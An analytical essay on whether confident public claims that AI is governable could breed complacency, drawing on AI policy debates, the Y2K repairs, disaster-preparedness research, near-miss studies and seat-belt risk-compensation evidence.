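# Complacency risks of confident claims that AI is governable

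## What it means to call AI governable, and why saying so could do harm

AI governance is the work of keeping the risks of artificial intelligence within limits that a society accepts. Governments contribute through laws and inspections, and companies through their own rules for testing and releasing models. Most of the current debate concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, because people expect the gravest harms from them. These models might help someone build a biological weapon or break into a power company's computers, and they might act against their developers' intentions.

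A governability verdict is a published judgement on whether rules and institutions can keep advanced AI within acceptable risk. Politicians, executives and researchers have issued many since 2023. Optimists often argue from history. They point out that people learned to live with cars and aircraft, that no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and that governments agreed to give up the chemicals that thin the ozone layer, and they conclude that similar measures should work for AI.

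Calling AI governable is a forecast that, unlike a weather forecast, can affect the outcome it predicts. Voters, legislators or engineers who read a confident statement that AI is under control may try less hard to keep it that way, and if control depends on their effort, the statement becomes less true. This reaction is complacency, which means less effort or vigilance than the actual risk warrants because of a belief that someone has the risk under control.

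### Three claims in one word

"AI is governable" can mean that governance is possible in principle, that it is likely if people make an effort, or that it is already happening. People slide between these meanings, but someone can consistently accept one and reject the next.

Someone who says AI can be governed in principle claims only that some set of rules would work if governments adopted it. Scher (2025) argues for this claim in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about a draft treaty he wrote with colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. To prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, the treaty would ban large AI training runs, gather AI chips in monitored buildings and send inspectors to check. Scher answers listeners who find the very idea of regulating AI crazy by citing nuclear arms control, the conventions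 on biological and chemical weapons, and the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty of 1987. He also warns them against hearing "Don't worry, it will be totally fine", and explains where these precedents fit badly. Governments own nuclear weapons, whereas private companies build AI. The market for ozone-destroying chemicals was worth about $10 billion, while Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, had a stock market value of $4 trillion, though this is only a rough comparison because market size and share value measure different things. Another difference favours the treaty, because a superintelligence that escaped control would threaten its builder too, whereas nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage over rivals.

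In the written version of the proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) call the plan "technically sufficient" if governments put it in place today, but add that the political will to do so does not yet exist. On their account, the plan is possible but not currently likely.

The Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates went further and made a forecast in *The risks of AI are real but manageable* (July 2023), writing, "The risks are real, but I am optimistic that they can be managed." His main reason was that people had managed the risks of new technologies before. After the first car crashes, they kept the car and adopted speed limits, licences and drunk-driving laws. In his view, the treaties and inspections of the nuclear non-proliferation regime had prevented all-out nuclear war, and he suggested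 a similar world body for AI. Gates attached the condition that "we need to move fast". He also set aside any future AI that could learn every task a person can, so applying his verdict to superintelligence stretches it beyond what he claimed.

By August 2026 Gates had taken back much of the historical argument. In *Guest essay* (2026), he calls analogies to the effects of past innovations "misleading", because no earlier technology spread so quickly or could take the place of human thought. He still uses the older institutions as models, though. According to Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (2026), he wants an international organisation with elements of nuclear inspection and aviation regulation, and he sees "a very high chance of a net negative outcome" on the current course. He still thinks governance is possible, but he no longer expects it unless governments change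 what they are doing.

The remaining claim is that AI is already being governed. In September 2026, after six companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House, President Trump's AI adviser David Sacks declared that they were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic had signed the accord, called it only "a start". Earlier that month, VandeHei (2026) wrote in *Behind the Curtain* that the White House, Congress and the leading companies had let AI grow "with no serious effort to control it", but that it was not too late to change. VandeHei and Sacks could both say "AI is governable" while holding nearly opposite views of whether it is being governed now.

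### Promises, institutes and laws

Whether AI is already being governed depends partly on what counts as governance. The measures people cite vary widely in force.

A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company or government that no law enforces. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, made such promises to the White House, and eight more joined in September. According to Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023), they promised to have people inside and outside the company test systems before release, spend on cybersecurity, label AI-generated content, and share information about risks. A company that breaks its promise may lose some of its reputation, but the promise itself gives no regulator the power to punish it. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, Ee and O'Brien note that the companies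 promised red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, without explaining how the results would affect the decision to release it. They could not yet tell whether the commitments would help bring about regulation or block it.

A summit declaration is a statement that governments sign at an international meeting, and its commitments are usually voluntary. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, signed the non-binding New Delhi Declaration in February 2026, according to the news site MeriTalk. "Secure and trusted AI" is one of its seven themes, which also include economic growth and AI for science.

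A safety institute is a government body that tests AI models and studies their risks. The British government founded the first in November 2023. These institutes often test models by agreement with the companies that make them, so an institute can have excellent scientists and still lack the power to stop a release, whereas an aviation regulator can ground an aircraft.

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy stating which model capabilities would trigger which safeguards. A company might commit, once a model can give a novice real help with a biological weapon, to guard the model's files more closely and release it only with filters on dangerous questions. Unless the law requires otherwise, the company sets the threshold, tests whether a model has reached it and can rewrite the policy.

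A binding measure is a legal duty backed by an authority that can investigate and penalise. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains such duties, and nearly all the car rules on Gates's list are binding too. Speed limits and drunk-driving laws show what binding measures can do, but they provide very little evidence about promises. Anyone who predicts from the history of the car that a voluntary accord will succeed needs a further argument.

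### The complacency argument

The worry about optimistic verdicts has five steps:

1. The verdict reaches people whose effort matters.
2. They believe it.
3. Belief lowers their effort or raises their risk-taking.
4. The outcome depends on that effort.
5. So the verdict makes good governance less likely.

Whether each of the first four steps fails depends on the audience, and four audiences matter most. Voters contribute attention and put pressure on the people they elect. Legislators contribute time and political capital, and they fund regulators. Developers decide how many people work on safety, how long to test, and whether to hold a model back. Investors can ask about these decisions before they invest.

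Step 1 is most plausible for voters and legislators, who hear about AI mostly through speeches and the news. A seminar talk like Scher's will mainly reach people who already work on the problem. A verdict tends to lose its conditions as it reaches a larger public. For example, *Why Bill Gates Isn’t Too Worried About the Risks of AI* (Henshall, 2023), a *Time* article summarising Gates's post, has a section headed "Take comfort from history". The text below the heading explains that governments, companies and people had acted to reduce earlier risks, but a reader who skimmed would have seen only the reassurance.

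Belief, step 2, is again more plausible for voters and legislators, because most of them cannot examine a model themselves and have to rely on what others say. Investors are in a similar position, though they can pay for advice. Developers see their own test results, so a politician's public assurance should influence them less, though they may be overconfident for other reasons. The choice of analogy may also affect what people believe. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* warns that the comparison with nuclear technology "risks inflating expectations" of how far the international community can control the spread of AI models.

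The argument depends mostly on step 3, which covers two different reactions. Voters and legislators who think that others have dealt with a problem may shift their effort to something else. Developers and investors may take more risks. A company that trusts the safeguards around it may release a model sooner, and its backers may fund a faster race. But believing that AI is governable can also increase effort, because people rarely work at something they consider hopeless. Scher cites his precedents to get listeners to take a treaty seriously. So a critic has to show not only that a verdict was optimistic, but also that the audience that heard it did less than it would otherwise have done.

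People who argue from history will find step 4 the hardest to deny, since their own examples show people working for the outcome. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* points out that only nine countries have nuclear weapons today and that this outcome "was hardly inevitable", because even countries of modest means could build the bomb with enough dedication. To reject step 4 for AI, one would have to think that the technology will turn out safe whatever people do, or that it will escape control whatever they do. In either case, a verdict on whether AI is governable would be harmless but useless. The step can also fail, less obviously, when the people who relax aren't the ones whose work determines the outcome. If voters relax but the outcome depends on engineers who keep working as before, their relaxing does no harm. The argument then needs a link between the two groups, for example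 that voters who relax stop pressing legislators, who then stop demanding safety work from developers.

Calling AI governable does harm if it makes good governance less likely than it would otherwise have been, even if the claim proves true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that good governance has an 80% chance if nobody is complacent, and that confidently saying success is likely lowers the chance to 65%. The statement is still correct, but it is self-undermining, because publishing it made the claimed outcome less likely. If the chance fell to 40%, the statement would be self-defeating, meaning that it would be false because someone published it and others believed it. A fixed-point model, which solves for a level of confidence that stays accurate after everyone has reacted to it, can separate the two cases.

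Among the three meanings of "governable", this argument applies most strongly to "already happening". A legislator who learns that a treaty could work in principle still has to negotiate it. One who learns that success is likely if people make an effort has at least heard that effort is required, provided the headline didn't leave that out. But someone who accepts that companies and governments are already managing the risk has a good reason to move on to another problem. They can reason correctly at step 3 and still become complacent because their belief at step 2 is false. That belief is easy to acquire because anyone can point to the signatures and institutes, while judging how much they restrain anyone takes expertise. If the claim is true, moving on is sensible and, by the definition above, not complacent.

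### Complacency and deliberate delay

The argument assumes that people act on a sincere belief. In deliberate delay, however, a speaker offers reassurance to reduce or postpone regulation, whether or not they believe what they say.

Gates now accuses much of the technology industry of something close to this. In an interview in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026), he describes executives who are "very worried" in private but tell one another to keep quiet because candour would hurt their fundraising. He names nobody, and this is one insider's account. *Lessons from Ozone* (2026) describes an older case, in which a chemical company made a conditional pledge in 1974, and suggests that the company "presumably believed" the conditions would never arise. The word "presumably" is appropriate because outsiders usually have to infer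 motives, and a financial interest does little to prove them. Henshall noted in 2023 that Gates still owned a stake in Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, which gave him a reason to reassure the public. He also opposed a pause in AI development, but the same post called for new laws.

Complacency and deliberate delay need different remedies. Better evidence about the risk can correct complacency, but it will do little to change a speaker who knew the risk all along. In that case the remedy has to be outside pressure or a binding measure. A single statement can involve both problems. Suppose an executive who fears the technology assures a committee that the industry has it under control, and the committee then drops a bill. The executive has delayed regulation on purpose, and the legislators, if they believed the assurance, were complacent.

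Legislators who quote an optimistic claim that AI is governable when they vote against a bill may not believe it. They may oppose the bill because they dislike regulation or fear that a rival country will pull ahead, and quote the claim only because it is convenient. In that case, the bill would have failed without the claim. To blame complacency for the bill's failure, one has to know what the legislators thought about the risk and have some idea of how they would have voted had they thought otherwise.

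## The preparedness paradox: when prevention works and looks unnecessary

Optimists about AI often point to past dangers that did little harm. That may be because people averted the danger or because it was small all along. The preparedness paradox occurs when successful prevention leaves so little visible harm that people conclude it was unnecessary.

Gates avoided this mistake in 2023 by crediting speed limits and treaties with the good results he described. Someone else could look at the same record and conclude that the harms people predict from new technology usually don't happen. That person would have a reason to relax about AI, and perhaps to cut the kind of effort that kept earlier dangers small.

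The preparedness paradox differs from the "prevention paradox", which the British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose described in the 1980s. Rose pointed out that a measure can greatly benefit a population while offering little to each person who takes part. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million people eat less salt and 500 of them avoid a stroke. The other 999,500 changed their diet without benefit, and nobody can tell who the 500 are. Rose's paradox would remain even if everyone knew exactly how many strokes the diet had prevented, but that knowledge would remove the preparedness paradox, which comes from not knowing what would have happened without the measure.

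### The Y2K repairs

People still argue about Y2K, the fear that computers would fail when the year 2000 began. From the 1960s, when storage was expensive, programmers commonly recorded years with two digits, writing 98 for 1998. A program that reads 00 as 1900 goes wrong when it compares a date in the old century with one in the new. It may reject a credit card that expires in 2000, or calculate that a small child is 95 years old. Computers had always had faults, but this one could affect a great many systems at once.

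In the lecture *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, Thomas (2017), a software engineer who had led Deloitte's international Y2K services, explains how the repairs worked. A company first had to list all its equipment and programs, which many found hard because they had lost track of their software. Its programmers could then expand every year to four digits, which removed the ambiguity but also required changes to every system that exchanged data. A cheaper method, called windowing, kept the two digits and had the program read 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019 and everything else as the 1900s, but this only postponed the problem. According to Scientific American's *Y2What?*, the work cost more than $100 billion in the United States and more than $250 billion worldwide. Thomas gives a worldwide range of $300 billion to $500 billion but warns that the evidence for it is poor.

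Some companies found out what an unrepaired system would do by setting its clock forward. When Chrysler did this at a car plant in 1997, the security system let nobody in or out and the time clocks stopped working. A Swedish nuclear operator tried it in 1998, and the computers shut the reactor down. Other tests found fewer faults. The food company Kraft checked 832 industrial controllers. Of these, 83 used dates, and about 4% of those (three or four controllers) had a fault. Kraft still considered each of these critical, because a malfunctioning controller can leave food undercooked.

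Failures still occurred after midnight, most of them small. Thomas's long list includes a New York video shop that billed a customer $91,250 for a film its computer recorded as a century overdue, and 15 reported nuclear reactor shutdowns in four countries. A faulty repair left the Pentagon unable to process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours. In the worst British case, software in nine hospitals miscalculated mothers' ages, and more than 150 pregnant women received wrong test results. Some women at high risk were told they needed no further tests. The error was found only after a health visitor noticed an unusual number of babies with Down's syndrome.

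By New Year's morning, visitors to survivalist websites were already asking how "media hype" had taken them in, Scientific American reported, while officials replied that they had averted the problem. Uenuma (2019) recalls in *20 Years Later, the Y2K Bug Seems Like a Joke* that Y2K soon became a punch line, and notes that both those who had predicted disaster and those who had dismissed it could say events had proved them right. Few people investigated which side was correct. In a report on the US Air Force's experience of Y2K, the National Academies say that the lack of catastrophe led many people to call it a hoax and "doubtless prevented extensive analysis after the fact".

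### The case that the repairs were mostly unnecessary

In *The Y2K scare* (2005), the Australian economist John Quiggin makes the sceptics' case in detail, relying on comparisons with people who did little to prepare. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and Italians repaired only critical systems. Eastern Europe and most poor countries almost ignored the problem. A semi-official British group advised travellers to stay away from Italy and Germany for five weeks around the new year. In a Gallup poll on 28 December 1999, 70% of Americans thought major Y2K problems were likely in other countries, but none occurred. Small businesses and schools that had done nothing also reopened with few problems.

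Sceptics had predicted this, which makes their case stronger than hindsight alone would. Quiggin's separate essay *Y2K* explains their reasoning during 1999. The consultancy Gartner had estimated that about 30% of the failures would occur before 2000, because many programs look ahead. When 1999 passed without a serious incident, the sceptics inferred that 2000 would be quiet even for the unprepared. *The Millennium Bug* (Anderson, 1999), published three weeks before the new year, reached a similar view from a survey of Cambridge University's 150 or so departments, institutes and colleges. Ross Anderson, a computer security researcher there, reported that none of the bugs found by then would have seriously harmed the university's operations if staff had ignored them until January. In July 1998 he had put the chance of no measurable economic damage at only 20%, so the evidence had changed his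 mind.

Defenders of the repairs answer that Italy and the small firms benefited from other people's work. Software companies fixed products they sold everywhere. Cambridge's large scanners would have failed without updates their manufacturers had already delivered. Thomas adds that programmers built automated tools that cut the cost of repair from $1 or $2 per line of code in 1996 to a few pennies, which let late starters catch up. Italy also spent money on its own repairs. According to figures Thomas quotes, it spent $97 per telephone line in 1999, compared with $195 in the United States and $38 in Venezuela. Because repairs had become cheaper, half the American rate might have paid for a good deal of work.

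Another reply is that some countries were less vulnerable. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) argued that developing countries depended far less on technology and were more used to coping when things went wrong. Quiggin accepts this for very poor countries but finds it absurd for Italy, where computers were everywhere. He argues that countries with older machines should, if anything, have suffered more.

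He also asks why Australia should not have copied Italy and waited for others to do the work. Some country had to go first, but a small one probably could have waited. He makes another good point about embedded systems, the chips inside lifts, pumps and other equipment. Officials had said organisations must check vast numbers of these devices one by one. A software company's update can protect thousands of customers who never look for the fault, but inspecting lifts in Sydney could not have helped anyone in Italy.

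The two sides agree on more than their slogans suggest. Quiggin accepts that the work prevented some minor problems, and he would have repaired the few systems that must never stop and left the rest to "fix on failure". Thomas accepts that people exaggerated the threat, partly to sell equipment and services and partly to get attention for a real problem. In a review of Quigley's *Responding to Crises in the Modern Infrastructure*, a study of how governments handled Y2K, Chris Bellamy wrote that governments "over-reacted to but, perhaps, also successfully headed-off ...". That seems about right, because repairs to shared software and critical systems probably prevented real failures, while much of the device-by-device checking probably achieved little.

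John Koskinen, who coordinated the American Y2K effort for President Clinton, told Uenuma that companies do not spend $100 billion on a problem they think is not serious. *A precautionary tale* (Phillimore and Davison, 2002) gives another reason to take this spending seriously. The corporations and governments that championed precaution on Y2K did not spend money on every warning, and routinely opposed precaution on environmental dangers such as global warming.

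Quiggin offers a different explanation, that the $100 billion reflected managers' fear of blame as well as their fear of the bug. A manager who skipped the repairs could be blamed, and in the United States sued, if anything failed. One who overspent ran almost no risk, because he could always attribute a January without failures to the repairs. People should also be careful with the preparedness paradox, because anyone whose warning doesn't come true can appeal to it in the same way.

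### How much a quiet outcome can teach

It helps to put numbers on the inference. Suppose that in December 1999 an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that the Y2K danger is real, meaning that unrepaired systems would probably fail on a serious scale, and a 50% chance that people have overstated it. The chance of a quiet January then depends on the danger and on the repairs:

| Situation | Chance of a quiet outcome |
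|---|---|
| Danger real, systems repaired | 95% |
| Danger real, systems not repaired | 10% |
| Danger overstated | 100% |

These figures are invented. Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability on new evidence, tells the observer to multiply each starting probability by the chance of what actually happened, and then to compare the results. January is quiet. An observer who remembers that engineers repaired the systems calculates:

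P(danger was real) = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.475 / 0.975 ≈ 49%

An observer who ignores the repairs uses 10% instead of 95%:

P(danger was real) = (0.5 × 0.10) / (0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.05 / 0.55 ≈ 9%

Two observers saw the same quiet January in 2000, but only one took the Y2K repairs into account. That observer learned almost nothing from it, because after the repairs a quiet month was nearly certain whether or not the danger had been real. The other became confident that the danger had never existed, only because they underestimated how likely a quiet month was if the danger had been real. A quiet January in a country that had spent $100 billion on repairs is not a good reason to believe that Y2K was overblown, though there may be other good reasons.

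A quiet January in Italy is much better evidence. Suppose the observer, now at 49%, learns of it. If Italy had repaired nothing and had not benefited from repairs made elsewhere, a real danger would have left a 10% chance of a quiet January there, and the observer's belief should fall to about 9%. But if Italy had made some repairs and used updated foreign software, that chance might be 60%, and the belief should fall only to about 36%. Quiggin and Thomas are in effect arguing about this chance. Settling the argument would have required records of what Italian firms had fixed and what they had received already fixed, and hardly anyone kept them.

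### Voters and prevention

If people undervalue prevention that works, politicians have little reason to pay for it. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, looked for this pattern in American elections. They matched federal spending on natural disasters in 3,141 counties and county equivalents with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood control and earthquake planning, and estimated how each affected the vote for the president's party. They controlled for lasting differences between counties, national swings, disaster damage and the party's previous result in the county.

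Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending, but preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote. When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the party's vote share there rose by about 0.8 percentage points, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000.

Yet preparedness was apparently the better use of money. Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar spent on it prevented about $7 of damage within a single four-year election cycle, and about $15 in total after counting later years and allowing for interest and depreciation. Given their standard error, the $7 could be less than $2 or as much as $13. The estimate is also an average over the projects the government chose, so the next project might do less. Even so, between 1985 and 2004 the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief, which voters rewarded, and $195 million on preparedness.

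This study only partly supports the preparedness paradox, though people often cite it as proof. Healy and Malhotra suggest, as one explanation among several, that voters cannot see how bad a disaster would have been without the preparation. But when they split relief into payments to individuals and help for communities, such as clearing debris, only the payments won votes. Voters may simply have liked receiving money. Clearing debris is visible, so it should have won votes too if the invisibility of prevention were the whole explanation.

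Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, object that Healy and Malhotra measured votes without asking voters what they wanted. They surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021, explained the difference between prevention and relief, and asked which the government should put first. Prevention was chosen by 69% and relief by 20%, and prevention still led after respondents read arguments against it. Respondents also favoured hypothetical governors who had spent more on prevention. People can overstate their support for prevention in surveys, but Gilens and colleagues also found that ballot measures to fund disaster prevention passed about as often as other ballot measures.

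Both results can be true if voters value prevention but rarely hear about it. Floods draw television crews and presidential visits, but strengthened levees seldom make the news. Gilens and colleagues cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than about prevention, which would give them little reason to publicise prevention. If so, the paradox is easier to fix than Healy and Malhotra's title implies, because officials could tell people what they prevented. They would need evidence, though, to distinguish themselves from officials who simply take credit for a year without disasters.

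### Near misses

Luck can also prevent a disaster. In a near miss, an event had a real chance of ending in disaster but happened not to. Near misses ought to worry people, since the same choices could end badly next time. But *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) argues that managers tend to count them as successes and so feel safer afterwards. In one experiment, participants judged a manager who had skipped checks on an unmanned spacecraft. Some read that the mission had gone well, and others that a fault had appeared after launch and only the chance position of the sun had saved the mission. Both groups rated the manager about equally well. A manager who made the same decisions but lost the spacecraft was rated lower.

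Ordinary households reason in a similar way. Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011), in *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, found that information about earlier near misses can lower people's sense of the risk and make them less likely to protect themselves. The researchers saw the effect in professional risk experts as well as the public, according to Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*.

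In later work, which the security expert Bruce Schneier quoted in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, the same three researchers found that people take more risk when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, but tend to become more careful when they see it as a disaster that almost occurred. A homeowner whose street stayed dry may think the house is safe, but may buy insurance if a tree fell beside it.

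Near misses and successful prevention therefore produce the same mistaken confidence. To correct it, people need to know what the prevention work achieved or, after a near miss, how little protected them.

### GPT-2 and the 2024 elections

Some warnings about AI have also been followed by little visible harm. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue any text it was given, and withheld the largest version because staff feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. The company released larger versions in stages over the spring and summer and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 is primitive by today's standards, and people now often cite the episode as an example of AI companies raising false alarms.

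The staged release of GPT-2 could explain the quiet months before November, but after that anyone could download the model, and no flood of machine-written propaganda followed. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, then at Brown University, had already published their own full-size copy in August. Like Italy in the Y2K case, their copy and the November release show what happened without the precaution. The better explanation is that the danger was overestimated. GPT-2 often lost coherence after a few paragraphs, and a propagandist could hire people who wrote better.

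Still, OpenAI said at the time that it was unsure of the decision and wanted to try out a cautious way of publishing research. It had not predicted a catastrophe. The worry came early, but it had a basis. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had shut down five covert influence operations that were using its much better models, though none had gained a large audience through them.

In January 2024, the World Economic Forum's annual survey of experts ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years. Many commentators expected deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings or images made with AI, to mislead voters in dozens of countries during that year's elections. That January, voters in New Hampshire received phone calls in which a cloned voice of President Biden urged them not to vote in the primary. Little of the predicted damage was visible after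 that. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, said AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during the year's major elections.

The case for crediting precaution is stronger here than it is for GPT-2. American regulators ruled within weeks that robocalls with cloned voices were illegal, and later fined the consultant behind the New Hampshire calls $6 million. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had refused more than 250,000 requests for images of the American candidates in the month before the vote. But many of those requests were surely jokes, so the number is weak evidence of how much harm the refusals prevented. People could also get such images elsewhere. From August 2024, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, produced pictures of the candidates with few restrictions, and free image generators had been available for two years.

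*We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes. Political Misinformation Is Not an AI Problem* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) offers a simpler explanation. Half of the cases it examined involved no intent to deceive. For the rest, it argues, a deceiver could have made something similar at little cost without AI, by mislabelling an old video or hiring an impersonator. If so, AI removed an obstacle that had never held propagandists back much, and the forecasters overestimated its effect. This is probably most of the answer, but researchers count the fakes that spread in public and see far less of what people send in private messages.

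Neither episode is a good example of the preparedness paradox, because in both the quiet lasted where precautions were weak or absent, so critics of complacency need better cases. Optimists, however, can infer little about other dangers from these two outcomes. Propaganda works only if it persuades large numbers of people who have many other sources of information, whereas a single successful biological attack could kill a great many people without persuading anyone. One would expect years without an attack if the danger were imaginary, but also if it were real and serious attempts were rare.

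### Telling prevention from exaggeration

The best evidence of whether a safeguard worked comes from comparing countries, companies or models that had it with those that didn't. If those without it had no more trouble, the safeguard probably did little. The comparison fails if the group without the safeguard benefits from the other group's precautions, as Italy did when software companies sent it their Y2K updates. With AI, the comparison can also fail because harm moves between companies. A fraudster refused by one company's chatbot may use another's. The first company then looks safer than the second, even if its refusals prevented no fraud.

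Direct trials avoid some of these problems. Chrysler staff set their plant's clocks forward and found themselves locked in, so the company did not have to argue about what would have happened there on 1 January 2000. AI developers can do something similar by giving a model the same dangerous task with its safeguards on and off. The difference in results measures what the safeguards do, at least in the laboratory. It does not show whether anyone outside would have attempted the task. Y2K engineers faced no equivalent question, because the date was certain to arrive.

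Forecasts help if people write them down beforehand, with probabilities, and state what they expect with and without the precaution. Anderson did much of this in 1998, and his later change of mind is informative because anyone can check it against his earlier figures. People who warn of an AI danger or dismiss it can explain any outcome afterwards if they never said what would count against their view. Warnings that look false may also weaken the response to later ones.

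Officials and companies could also keep records of the faults they fix and the attempts they block, with an honest estimate of what each would have caused. Thomas listed Y2K faults that engineers had caught in time, but he gathered many of them years later from news reports and personal contacts. Records made at the time would be more convincing, especially if they included the many faults that would have caused only minor problems, such as a wrong date on a printout.

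The paradox explains less about attitudes to AI now than it might have in 2024, because it depends on a lack of visible harm, and the publicised AI incidents of 2026 have made harm visible. People could still think precautions are unnecessary against dangers that have not yet appeared, such as an AI-assisted biological attack. After incidents that caused little damage, they may be more tempted to make the mistake Dillon and Tinsley describe and treat a lucky escape as proof that the safeguards worked.

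## Risk compensation: when a feeling of safety leads to more risk

Risk compensation occurs when people who believe they are safer take more risk, which cancels part or all of the safety gained. A driver with better brakes, for example, may follow the car in front more closely. This problem arises when people trust a precaution, and is different from people abandoning a precaution because they think it was unnecessary.

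The psychologist Gerald Wilde made a stronger claim in 1982, called risk homeostasis. He compared people to thermostats. In his account, each person accepts a certain level of risk, and when a road or car becomes safer, they change their behaviour until the risk returns to that level. If Wilde was right, better brakes cannot lower the accident rate for long, and a lasting drop requires people to become willing to accept less risk.

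Supporters of this view often cite Sweden, which switched to driving on the right in September 1967. Drivers expected danger and took more care, so crashes fell, but the rate returned to about its old level within two years as the danger began to seem ordinary. Temporary speed limits probably explain part of the dip. Longer-term data count against the idea that people keep their risk at a fixed level. In the United States, yearly road deaths fell from about 26 per 100,000 people in 1966 to about 11 in 2019, even though Americans drove far more. Wilde could answer that Americans had come to accept less risk, but that answer could explain any result unless someone measures the accepted level separately.

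Even partial compensation can do harm, especially when people feel safer but aren't, so critics of optimistic verdicts on AI don't need to rely on Wilde's theory.

### How much safety compensation can cancel

Total harm is the hazard of each unit of activity multiplied by the amount of activity. For cars, this could be the number of crashes per mile multiplied by the miles driven. If a safety measure cuts the hazard by a fraction s, and people respond by raising their activity by a fraction r, then:

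share of the original harm that remains = (1 − s)(1 + r)

If new brakes halve the number of crashes per mile and people then drive 40% more, total crashes fall to 0.5 × 1.4 = 70% of the original number. That is a 30% reduction instead of the 50% engineers expected, so the extra driving cancels 40% of the expected gain. In general, if a safety measure cuts crashes per mile by a fraction s and driving rises by a fraction r, the share of the gain lost is r(1 − s)/s.

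| Cut in hazard (s) | Rise in activity (r) | Harm remaining | Share of expected gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| 50% | 40% | 70% | 40% |
| 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 40% | 14% | 4% |
| 0% | 40% | 140% | no gain to lose |

Extra risk-taking can't easily cancel the benefit of a very effective safeguard. If the safeguard removes 90% of the hazard, people would have to do ten times as much of the risky activity to restore the original level of harm.

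In the last row, people believe they are safer but aren't. The extra risk they take depends on how safe they think they are, while s depends on how safe they really are. Suppose a company believes that a filter stops half of all dangerous uses of a model, and so opens the model to 40% more users. If the filter really stops only 20%, harm is 0.8 × 1.4 = 1.12 times what it would be with no filter and no new users, an increase of 12%. If the filter does nothing, harm rises by the full 40%. A verdict that AI is governable is like the useless filter. Sacks's assurance about the White House accord made no model safer, so nothing would have offset any extra risk that people took because of it.

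The formula assumes that every extra unit of activity is equally dangerous, which is more accurate for miles driven than for AI. A company that feels safe may add users, but it may also build a more capable model or let the model act with less supervision. Doubling a model's capability could more than double the harm it can do, in which case the formula would understate the damage from risk compensation.

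### What drivers and cyclists do

Much of the evidence comes from cars. In the mid to late 1960s, the American government required carmakers to fit seat belts for all occupants, steering columns that absorb energy in a crash, padded instrument panels and other safety features, according to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman tested whether the rules had saved lives. He used the pattern of road deaths from 1947 to 1965 to predict the death rate without the rules, then compared his prediction with the actual rate up to 1972. The two were about equal. His most confident conclusion, quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023), was that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate". He believed that fewer people had died inside cars, but that drivers had become less careful and killed more pedestrians and others outside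 them.

Peltzman's result depends on the trend line behind his prediction, and a slightly different line would have given a different answer. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, pointed out that other researchers had already found that seat belts and safer designs substantially reduced deaths among occupants. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some compensation in data over time, but the engineering gains appeared to "swamp" it. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's own model with richer data and found that the rules had saved lives and that there was little or no compensation. But Chirinko and Harper (1993), in *Buckle up or slow down?*, later estimated that compensation was large enough to weaken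 the rules considerably, though their estimates were imprecise.

The disagreement is partly due to the data. *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* notes that most tests found some compensation but relied on aggregate figures. National totals can't show whether the drivers who took more risks were the ones with safer cars.

Cohen and Einav (2003) had a better test in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*. Almost every American state passed a seat belt law, but at different times, which let the researchers compare belt use and deaths across states and years from 1983 to 1997. A belt protects only the person wearing it, so if belted drivers become careless, more pedestrians and cyclists should die where belt use is higher. Cohen and Einav found no significant sign of this. Belt use reduced total deaths, though by less than the government's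 road safety agency had estimated. That gap doesn't necessarily mean that drivers compensated, because the people most likely to crash may be the last to start wearing belts.

Mandatory seatbelt laws were associated with 4 to 6% fewer deaths among vehicle occupants. *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, a reassessment by Anderson and colleagues, reproduced this estimate, then added 22 years of data and newer statistical methods. The updated estimate was a 5 to 9% reduction for laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, according to FORRT's *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, an entry in a database of replications.

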